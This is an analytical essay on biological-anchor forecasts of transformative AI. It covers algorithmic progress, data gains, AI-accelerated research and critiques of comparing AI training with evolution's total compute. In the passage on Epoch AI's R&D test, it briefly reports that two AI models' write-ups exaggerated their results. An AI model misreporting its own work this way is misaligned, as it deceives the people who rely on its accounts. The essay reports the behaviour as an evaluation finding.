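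This dependence on scale makes G uncertain in both directions. Experiments on small models may underestimate how much computation research will save at the enormous sizes in Cotra's table. But if one discovery produced most of a decade's gain, the smooth annual rate is partly an average over a rare event, and sustaining that rate for another decade may require another discovery as large as the Transformer.

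#### Better data

Developers also save computation by choosing better training text, which has no clear counterpart in evolution. Patel and Han (2026) separated the gains from better data from those due to model improvements in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. At 1e19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

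The recipes alone improved by only about 1.2-fold a year, slightly less than Cotra assumed for algorithms. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models matters little. Their models were very small, and small models benefit most from careful selection of text. Much research on architecture also aims to make large training runs possible, for example by preventing the training signal from exploding. A test at 1e19 FLOP can't measure that benefit.

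| What was improving | Period | Fall in computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers at AlexNet's level | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Language models, Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Small language models, Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold, of which 1.5 from data and 1.2 from recipes |
| Leading models, Crox's figure from Epoch AI | 2020 to 2025 | 3-fold |
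| Cotra's assumption for a transformative model | From 2020 | 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold |

Better data counts as a saving in a forecast because it lowers the FLOP developers need. But it's weaker evidence that researchers are good at searching for designs, because people wrote the training text for other reasons and researchers learned to select the useful parts.

### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI used log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and now employs Cotra, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models tested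 on the same sample of OpenAI's code, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

This is surprising because, under the standard scaling laws, each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computation than the last. If computation grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly.

The acceleration may still have little to do with faster research. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If OpenAI then solved the problem, its models would have gained two years of ordinary research and a large increase in computation at once. The data fit this account quite well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,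 released almost three years later, and then improved sharply with GPT-6.2. It also notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the early scores.

Even a perfect record of loss wouldn't be enough to calculate the rate of algorithmic progress without knowing how much computation each model used, and it would omit any gains made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

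Scores of this kind depend on a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The faster growth began roughly when companies started training models to reason. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed during much of that period, so any forecast that converts loss into effective computation would have missed one of the largest recent improvements.

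### Could progress close the whole gap?

The figure of 1e41 FLOP for evolution is 17 orders of magnitude larger than the unadjusted lifetime figure of 1e24. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in about 36 years at a rate of 3-fold a year, or about 150 years at 1.3-fold.

Neither number is a forecast. Starting from 17 OOM assumes that 2020 methods searched no better than evolution, and Cotra gave only a 10% probability to the hypothesis closest to this. Her central estimate put 2020 methods 6.5 OOM ahead of evolution. Developers also don't have to wait for the requirement to fall to 1e24 FLOP, because their budgets grow in the meantime and can meet a higher requirement.

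The rate may also change. Between 2012 and 2025, the number of AI researchers and the computation available to them grew very quickly, and progress might have slowed without that growth. If a company has to double its research inputs for each doubling in efficiency, progress stops when the inputs stop growing. Sustaining 3-fold annual progress for 36 years would require decades of growth in research effort or a new source of it, such as AI systems.

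### What the experiments use

The savings described so far cover only the final training run, but finding better methods takes computation too. Cotra expected projects eventually to use 2 to 10 times as much computation as their final runs, while Ben Cottier and colleagues, in a 2024 study of training costs, assumed 1.2 to 4 times as much. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final run of its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, it noted that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

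Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in the previous year. Most of this went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released, so the total was more than twice what the final training runs used. This is consistent with Cotra's prediction for mature projects. If the total is less than ten times what the final runs used, including these experiments would reduce G by less than one order of magnitude.

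A company also benefits from experiments at other companies and universities, including failed ones. A generous upper bound for the whole field's computation is about 3e30 FLOP, which is what 100 million leading AI chips, probably more than the world has, would perform in a year at 1e15 FLOP/s each. Actual research has used less, since chips often sit idle and spend much of their time serving users. Even the upper bound is about a thirty-billionth of evolution's total.

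If a transformative model appeared within the next year or so, the entire search for it would therefore have used at least 10 OOM less computation than evolution did. This can't show that G is 10, because no such model exists yet. If developers have to keep searching for decades with ever more chips, the total could be much closer to 1e41.

Researchers also run far fewer trials than evolution did and put far more computation into each one. At an average of 1e20 FLOP per experiment, the ceiling would allow 3e10 experiments, while evolution's total covers about 1e31 worm lives at 1e10 FLOP each. Running fewer, larger trials makes sense only if researchers choose what to test much better than chance.

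### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Economists study a narrower form of the question about research and search. If a company can't get more chips, how much can it gain from more or better researchers? The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. A common formula for research output R is:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

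L is research labor, K is experiment compute, and a sets how much weight labor gets. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a). Suppose that a is 0.5 and K stays fixed while labor grows:

| Elasticity, σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

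When σ is below 1, thinking and experiments are complements, so without more experiments, researchers soon reach a limit that no amount of extra thinking can overcome. When σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments indefinitely, though less and less efficiently.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of chips and researchers changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. If the relative price of computation halves, a company with a σ of 2.58 will use six times as much computation per researcher, while a company with a σ of 0 won't change its mix.

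Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so researchers and computation looked like good substitutes. They then assumed that ideas need testing at close to the size of the leading AI models. Under that assumption, research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, and each experiment now takes more computation because the AI models have grown. The estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero, which makes the inputs almost perfect complements. The data cover only four companies and about a decade, which is too little to determine which assumption is right.

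The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found only at large scale favor the second model. If researchers can't tell from small experiments which ideas will work in large models, good judgment about small experiments doesn't help much. But Davidson has argued that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though companies have been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments as models have grown. A slowdown would be expected if such experiments were the main constraint.

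In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that limited computation would slow research done by AI but think there are plausible ways around it. Better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a test needs a tenth as much, the same chips can run ten times as many tests. This helps most when researchers test ideas at a fixed level of performance. If they use every saving to build larger models and need to test ideas on those, the number of experiments doesn't rise.

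The two estimates imply very different futures for AI research, but they matter less for G. The elasticity describes what happens when labor grows and computation doesn't, starting from today's mix. It doesn't measure how many trials human judgment has already saved. Even if extra researchers could at most double the present rate of progress, G might still be 10, because people had already ruled out most bad designs.

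### The researchers' own brains

A FLOP budget leaves out human thinking, so research seems to replace search without using any computation. Suppose 100,000 researchers each work for ten years. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 7e6 seconds, so at 1e15 FLOP/s their brains perform about 7e27 FLOP. Including nights and weekends raises the total to about 3e28 FLOP, which is still more than 12 OOM below 1e41.

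Adding the researchers' upbringing doesn't change this much. Raising and educating 100,000 people takes 1e29 FLOP, at 1e24 FLOP each. Researchers also rely on mathematics, language and engineering from earlier generations, but even if each of the roughly 1e11 people ever born had performed 1e24 FLOP, the total would be 1e35, a millionth of evolution's. The exact figure for the brain matters less than it might seem, because a higher estimate of FLOP per neuron would raise the totals for people and worms together.

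The computation in researchers' brains therefore can't account for the savings. A forecast has to count only the computation that remains, so it can leave out the 1e41 FLOP of evolution that produced those brains. Researchers' ideas do depend on that evolution, but it doesn't have to be repeated, because the people who will do the research already exist.

### When AI does the research

Anyone who runs an AI model can count the FLOP it uses to do research. A model that uses 1e11 parameters for each token and writes 100 tokens a second performs about 2e13 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the usual estimate for a human brain. A million copies writing continuously for a year would perform about 6e26 FLOP, less than the roughly 1e27 used by the largest training runs of 2026. Reading long documents and code would increase this total, perhaps several times over. Even so, the thinking would take little computation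 compared with evolution's total, and the value of the work would depend on how good the ideas are.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they had prior knowledge of it.

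At $2 per chip-hour, $5,000 pays for about 4e21 FLOP if the chips run at 40% of 1e15 FLOP/s. That is a small budget for a leading company, and finding the original method may have taken more computation. The test also covers only one invention. But the models had been trained on a vast amount of human research and could run their own experiments, so the result is decent evidence that AI systems still rarely showed good judgment about new methods in the autumn of 2026. The history of the LSTM and AutoML-Zero suggests that this kind of judgment saves the most computation.

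#### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI systems are more useful inside a research organization, where people can choose the problems and check the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress.

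METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

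The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of this kind could imply very fast algorithmic progress. Suppose that capability scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective computation, and that effective computation had been growing at the industry's rate of 10.7-fold a year. Doubling the pace of capability gains would then require effective computation to grow about 114-fold a year. If physical computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 32-fold. If the pace instead rose by a factor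 of 1.4, METR's lower estimate, algorithms would have to supply about 8-fold. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much a forecast depends on which estimate is right.

The acceleration may also have a simpler cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, responds to METR's report by noting that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025, which could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. This explanation is hard to dismiss, since coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain the first doubling. METR itself thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has kept progress fast since then.

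Other evidence suggests that AI has at least increased the amount of research labor. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, Thomas Kwa cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argues that under standard economic assumptions, this makes its researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding took half their time and σ between coding and other work is 1, eight times as much code multiplies research labor by the square root of 8, or 2.8. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful.

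Putting that 2.8 into the earlier formula, with experiment compute fixed, gives progress 1.5 times as fast if σ between labor and computation is 0.5, 1.7 times if it is 1 and 1.8 times if it is 2. METR's range includes all three, so we can't tell from a small increase in labor whether computation will soon limit research or never will. The difference between those two cases becomes large once labor has grown a hundredfold.

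Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's acceleration counts against the extreme view that more research labor barely helps without more computation. But it doesn't test the moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that computation will limit research to several times its present pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives more weight to the possibility that the acceleration compounds. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

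Davidson has suggested that companies train models using their newest algorithms but only the previous year's computation, then publish how much computation the old algorithms would have needed to match them. A large saving at fixed scale would show that research can keep replacing computation even when the supply of chips stops growing.

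## Is evolution the wrong comparison?

Algorithmic progress increases G, the efficiency gain over evolution, but G is only useful if evolution's total of 1e41 FLOP is a useful benchmark. The earlier objections, about simulated environments and the possibility that Earth was unusually lucky, would change that total. Other critics reject the comparison whatever the total is, because they think designing a machine is too different from evolving an animal.

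### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes the best-known version of this objection, in a fictional dialogue with past and present forecasters. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they know less about how brains compute than about how bodies turn food into energy. He thinks researchers' use of computation is also too unlike evolution's for evolution's total to be relevant. (The total in the dialogue is 1e43, which he half remembers from an unnamed forecaster around 2006, not Cotra's 1e41.)

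Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed, and human-level AI would arrive, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. According to Yudkowsky, when human-level AI arrives depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available hardware but nothing comparable for the other two factors.

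*Biological Anchors* illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. If the length of ships doubles every 18 years, this will happen in 2052, the median year in Cotra's model, though the calculation makes the Moon about ten times too small. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate the size of ships when spaceflight depends on inventing rockets.

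Computation is a better measure than watts or the length of ships. Building longer ships never brought anyone closer to space, but larger training runs have produced more capable models, and the improvement has often been close to what the scaling laws predicted. It is therefore reasonable to compare AI systems by the computation they use. But we can't work out from this how many FLOPs in a data center are equivalent to one FLOP in a worm, which is what G is supposed to measure, and Yudkowsky is right that biology alone can't supply that number.

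### A limit instead of a date

Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra models the development of transformative AI as one enormous run of trial and error, and he thinks developers almost certainly won't build it that way. He finds it more likely that narrow systems will spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader, until some combination of them can automate enough research. He also expects obstacles that the model leaves out, such as a lack of suitable training data. He therefore uses the anchors to judge which forecasts are reasonable, not to find the most likely year.

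Cotra projects that by 2100, developers will be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history performed. Karnofsky would be significantly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then, and he judges the chance that it will to be two in three. His own estimate for 2060, when developers could afford almost any training run that people now imagine needing, is 50%. He could understand an estimate of 25% or 75%, but not one outside that range. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, which on most topics would mean 60% to 65% to him, but he lowered the figure because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic.

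The difference between evolution and research doesn't make the upper bound useless, because an upper bound doesn't require the two processes to be alike. If someone knows how to walk to a city, the walking time is an upper bound on how long the trip needs to take, even if they end up going by train.

Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone knows how to reach human-level intelligence. Cotra's neural-network anchors assume that something like the architectures of 2020 would get there with enough computation, which he thought was probably false. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level people then expected of GPT-4. If so, her figures wouldn't be an upper limit on the computation needed, because no amount would be enough with those architectures.

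This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's dates were too late. If her route works but is inefficient, it sets an upper bound, and a better method could bring AI sooner. If it doesn't work, AI depends on a discovery that nobody can date, and her forecast might be too early. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself in the dialogue and admits there is "some justice" to it. He responds that we can learn very little about dates from biological estimates, and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

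For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a range from evolution's total computation to that of a single brain. In 1960, the known route to human-level AI that needed the least computation might have been an enormous evolutionary tournament between programs, at 1e43 operations. He writes that gradient descent has since cut the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, and he expects further discoveries to move it closer to the brain's. That cut gives 1e33, close to Cotra's genome anchor of 3e33 and her medium-horizon figure of 3e34. He calls this only a clever argument for people who are making an error anyway. But the similar figures suggest that he and Cotra disagreed less about how good the methods of 2020 were than about how quickly and smoothly they would improve.

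He also argues that the requirement could eventually fall below what a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can complete only about 100 sequential steps while it recognizes an object, and it compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of sequential steps. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but often not the reverse. The lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP is therefore not a lower limit, and G could in principle exceed 17 orders of magnitude. This seems right, but it doesn't help predict when anyone will find such a design.

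### Did new methods break the estimate?

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumption of steady progress by applying it to the past. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 could train networks only a few layers deep and had no standard way to turn much more computation into much better results.

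*Biological Anchors* collects several replies. Mark Xu, a commenter, suggested that each algorithm benefits from extra computation only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. Christiano gave an example from chess. With modern software, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship would have needed about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. But software matters far more for matching the programs of 2015, because the old programs can't reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware.

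The measured saving from research therefore depends on the target. It is modest if the old methods could reach the target, and may be infinite if they couldn't. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale fits this pattern. The methods of 2020 may be unable to produce a transformative model, in which case Cotra's central quantity, the computation needed with those methods, doesn't exist.

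Carl Shulman replies, also in *Biological Anchors*, that computation has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and that much software progress followed from better hardware. If researchers usually find new methods soon after they have enough computation to test them, new methods will arrive roughly on the schedule a compute forecast implies. The history of deep learning partly supports this. Backpropagation was well known by 1986 but became dominant only after 2012, when graphics chips made large networks practical. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, found it suspicious that one smooth relationship between computation and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

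Astral Codex Ten concludes that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect had happened by early 2026. The biggest change was reasoning models, which arrived around 2024, after which the length of the tasks that models can complete grew faster. But these models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they have gone far beyond the level at which Yudkowsky thought progress would stop. He was talking about the exact GPT design, which developers have since changed in many ways, but a forecast can hold even if the design changes.

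One of those changes, the adoption of mixture-of-experts networks, is a good test of Yudkowsky's argument. Only part of such a network works on each token. He used the technique as an example of a fairly small advance that could ruin Cotra's calculations if it saved computation faster than she assumed. Many developers adopted it, including DeepSeek for its V3 model, and algorithmic progress as a whole turned out much faster than her rate. This made her date wrong, as he had warned. But forecasters could keep her framework and correct the date by changing only the assumed rate of progress, from about 1.3-fold a year to 3-fold.

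Yudkowsky also argued more generally that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce AI, researchers would probably find something better first. Astral Codex Ten describes this reasoning as basically right, although deep learning itself succeeded quickly. But deep learning could also have stalled with nothing ready to replace it. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Jennifer Lin could imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years.

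His other complaint was that Cotra's median was about 30 years away, as AI forecasts have tended to be for decades. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but her method doesn't always give 30 years. With the growth rates measured by 2025, it gave 2030.

### Writing the genome by hand

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome with the code that programmers write to set up and train a model. A person's learning then corresponds to the training run, and an adult to the trained model. Many researchers instead compare evolution with gradient descent and the human brain with the trained model, which Byrnes thinks matches the wrong parts. On Byrnes's view, programmers do evolution's job, so no automated search over learning algorithms is necessary, except perhaps to adjust some settings.

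He points out that engineers have usually designed things without using evolutionary search. The Wright brothers, for example, studied birds and tested wings. People also designed the learning algorithms in common use.

His more interesting argument is that automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated for anyone to write. For example, a computer can run a program that recognizes trucks thousands of times a second, but nobody could list everything that makes a truck look like a truck. Testing a learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks on a supercomputer, but the algorithm rests on a few fairly simple principles that people can understand.

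Automated search would also be slow. Children take years to build a basic understanding of the world, and Byrnes thinks an early artificial learner would need at least weeks or months. If each test takes a month, a project has time for only 120 rounds in ten years, however many computers it owns. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates in each round supplies at most about 10 bits of information, so the whole search would supply at most about 1,200 bits, compared with up to 6 billion bits in the human genome. Byrnes expects programmers to instead study each result, work out what went wrong and change the design themselves.

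Finally, Byrnes thinks a learner discovered inside a neural network would run inefficiently. To sort a list, for example, it would have to multiply large matrices, whereas an ordinary program could use the chip's much faster operations for comparing numbers. He expects this to slow the learner by orders of magnitude. One commenter expects a slowdown of much less than tenfold, because developers can choose a network whose operations suit the chip.

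If Byrnes is right, G could be very large. His analogy is essentially the assumption behind Cotra's lifetime anchor. But his view also makes a compute forecast much less useful, because the date would depend on when somebody has the right idea, and nobody can predict that from a graph of computing power. Developers have probably already passed the lifetime anchor's median, which is consistent with his view if nobody has written the algorithm yet.

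#### Learners that nobody designed

Readers of *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* objected that automated searches had already discovered learning algorithms. Examples include AutoML-Zero and a 2021 study in which John Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved rules for reinforcement learning. The search in that study rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method. Byrnes replied that it had filled one gap in thousands of lines of human-written code. He calculated that the missing piece contained at most 104 bits, and said the search's designers had made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the options.

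In-context learning is a better counterexample, since gradient descent found it. Byrnes doesn't think it is the right kind of learning for human-level AI, because a prompt has limited room and the model needs further training to keep building on what it works out. In 2021, one commenter saw the limits of in-context learning as a reason to raise an estimate of the computation required from about 1e28 to 1e33 operations, but not to rule the approach out. The higher estimate lowers G from 13 orders of magnitude to 8, measured against evolution's 1e41 operations.

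Later evidence partly supports each of them, since models now learn a lot from long prompts but still don't build up lasting knowledge on the job. People designed the Transformer and the training process, and training then produced the learner. Human design has therefore replaced part of evolution's search, but less than Byrnes's analogy suggests.

### Learning that dies with the animal

An animal's genes don't record what it learned. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses this fact to argue against a sudden jump in AI abilities, but it also matters for estimates of computation. A human brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Over the same generation, the mix of genes in the population changes slightly, once, and everything the brain learned is lost unless culture passes it on. Pope calculates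 that even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of it, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

AI developers use computation differently. Pope notes that they get the best results by training one large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting each after recording its score. Each update to the large model builds on the ones before it.

Cotra's total consists mostly of tiny worms, not people, so AI training is not a billion times more efficient than evolution, and G is less than 9 orders of magnitude. A worm that lives for 1e6 seconds would make only 2 million updates at Pope's rate, which lowers the factor to about 6 orders of magnitude. Even this is too high, because much of what a worm's nervous system does is control its movements, not learn. The worm's life also tested its genes for selection, so the computation was useful even though the learning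 was lost.

Developers also discard most of their small test models, and they usually train each new large model from scratch. Pope answers that reusing old models wouldn't save much because each new one uses so much more computation. If every run uses three times as much as the last, all the earlier runs together use only half as much as the newest. He also doubted that tuning GPT-4 had used as much computation as its final run. That may have been too optimistic as a general rule, given how much computation OpenAI later used for experiments. Still, a factor of two or three is very small compared with a factor of a million.

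The loss of each animal's knowledge may even have helped evolution produce better learners. Byrnes notes that a learner that already knows the answers gains little from getting better at learning. A genome is too small to store much knowledge, so selection had to favor brains that learn quickly. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint in the journal eLife, combined simulated selection with ordinary training. The evolved networks were initially no better than untuned ones, but they reached their best performance after a little more training. One reviewer thought the method was incomplete, so this is weak evidence.

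If developers need a similar process to produce a fast learner, they will have to discard knowledge repeatedly and lose some of the saving. Pope cites evidence that they may not need one. One meta-learning method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and other researchers later got about the same performance with almost no inner loop. Those experiments used small tasks, but large language models have also learned to learn from their prompts without anyone restarting them millions of times. Pope's argument therefore supports a real saving, perhaps of several orders of magnitude. Part of this saving overlaps with the advantage of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's connections directly and so keeps what the network has learned.

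### A search space nobody can write down

All these arguments assume that researchers could fall back on an evolutionary search. Lin questions this because someone must first decide which designs the search can consider, and she argues that nobody knows how to describe a set of designs that includes something like the brain and is also practical to search.

Ahuja and Schmidt quote her reasons for thinking that evolution searched a much larger space than the algorithms of 2020 cover. The brain's connections form a complicated pattern, and signals run backward as well as forward. Its rules for changing from one moment to the next seem more complicated than those of artificial networks. Its structure also changes during life, whereas an ordinary network's is fixed before training.

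A space of every possible program would include a working design, but the search might never find it, since good programs were extremely rare even among AutoML-Zero's short ones. A smaller space, like the one for DARTS, is easy to search but may leave out the design that matters. Lin suggests that trying every design would give an upper bound on the computation. That bound is correct but too large to be much use, since 200 yes-or-no choices already allow about 1e60 designs.

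Chemistry provided a ready-made search space for natural selection. Genes, proteins and growing cells turned out to be a good medium for building nervous systems. Simulating this medium in detail would take far more than 1e41 FLOP, and a simplified version might leave out whatever made it work. Lin's objection is therefore a serious problem for the claim that evolution's total compute is an upper bound.

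The effect on a forecast depends on how likely the brain is to have some essential ingredient outside the space researchers would search. In the comments on *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, one reader put the chance at 5% at most and thought Cotra would say about 10% and Lin about 50%. Lin agreed with this description of the dispute and said the uncertainty could outweigh everything else in the forecast.

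A rough calculation supports her. Cotra's model puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at almost 80%, with a 10% weight on the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough. Raising that weight to 50%, and shrinking the others in proportion, lowers the chance to about 44% and moves the median past 2100, a bigger change than any plausible correction to the number of worms would make. Lowering the weight to 5% raises the chance to about 84%.

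The reader mainly argued that the history of AI doesn't suggest a missing ingredient. This argument has become stronger since Lin's 2022 review. Transformer-based models have learned programming, mathematics and many other skills without anything like the brain's feedback connections or changing structure. Lasting learning on the job could still require something new, so the objection still has some merit, but 50% now looks too high.

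### Using what evolution already found

AI researchers started with more than evolution had when the first animals with neurons appeared. Their own brains are products of evolution, they can study other brains, and they train models on text that people wrote. Some of what looks like efficient search may therefore be reuse of what evolution already produced.

Researchers' most obvious inheritance from evolution is their brains. Their ability to reason about causes, make plans and understand diagrams took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. They also know that a network of simple cells can produce intelligence, so they have reason to search among networks rather than all possible machines. Some designs come more directly from biology. In 1980, for example, Kunihiko Fukushima based an early convolutional network on what neuroscientists had learned about vision in cats.

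Existing text may be the largest advantage AI developers have over evolution. A model that learns to predict a chemistry textbook doesn't need to repeat the experiments or evolve the curiosity that led people to do them. Its training data also includes many examples of people explaining, arguing and correcting their mistakes. Evolution had to produce animals that could do these things before there were any examples to learn from.

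The size of G depends on how much of this history we charge to the AI project. Suppose that a transformative model takes 1e31 FLOP to train, Cotra's short-horizon figure, and that a billion people wrote its training text:

| What the total includes | Total, in FLOP | Gain over evolution |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | 1e31 | 10 OOM |
| The upbringing of the billion writers | 1e33 | 8 OOM |
| The lives of everyone ever born | 1e35 | 6 OOM |
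| The evolution of brains | 1e41 | None |

The first row is the right one for estimating when developers can afford the model, since the people, books and evolved brains already exist. A forecast can therefore be correct even if most of the apparent gain comes from inheritance.

The first row doesn't show how well researchers search from scratch, because they have never worked from scratch. The last row makes any gain impossible by definition, and most of the computation it counts went to worms and other animals that contributed nothing to AI. The right figure is somewhere in between, but there is no obvious way to measure it. The first row is still a good guide to how long researchers will take when they build on the same earlier work, but not to how quickly they could find a new approach without that help.

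Games provide a partial test, because a computer can generate its own experience. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It didn't need examples of human play, but it was still given a good deal. Go has simple rules and a definite winner, people had designed the learning algorithm, and the network was convolutional.

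The inheritance objection affects a forecast if the inheritance runs out before AI becomes transformative. Text is plentiful for programming and chemistry but not for skills that people rarely write down, such as managing a difficult project over several years, and there is none for abilities that no human has. Patel and Han's finding that better data accounted for most of the recent gains in small models raises a similar worry. If developers have been saving computation largely by choosing better human text, progress from that source will slow once they have found the best text. They would then have to get more from simulations, experiments and practice, where the gain over evolution may be smaller.

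### How much weight should evolution get?

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gave two reasons for cutting the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. The first is that gradient descent is a much more efficient search method than evolutionary algorithms. The second is the inheritance objection, that developers can build human knowledge into their systems and so skip large parts of evolution. Both are good reasons to lower the weight in a forecast, but only the first is evidence that research is efficient in its own right.

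He also published weights for his independent view, which takes account of things the model leaves out, such as wars and economic crises:

| Hypothesis | Cotra | Hobbhahn's adjusted model | Hobbhahn's independent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 35% | 31% |
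| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The weights in each column add up to 90%. Doubts like Lin's belong in the remaining 10%, and lowering the evolution anchor's weight alone doesn't address them. Someone who thinks gradient descent will work should move weight from evolution to the hypotheses that require less compute, while someone who thinks even a rerun of evolution might fail should move it to the remaining 10%.

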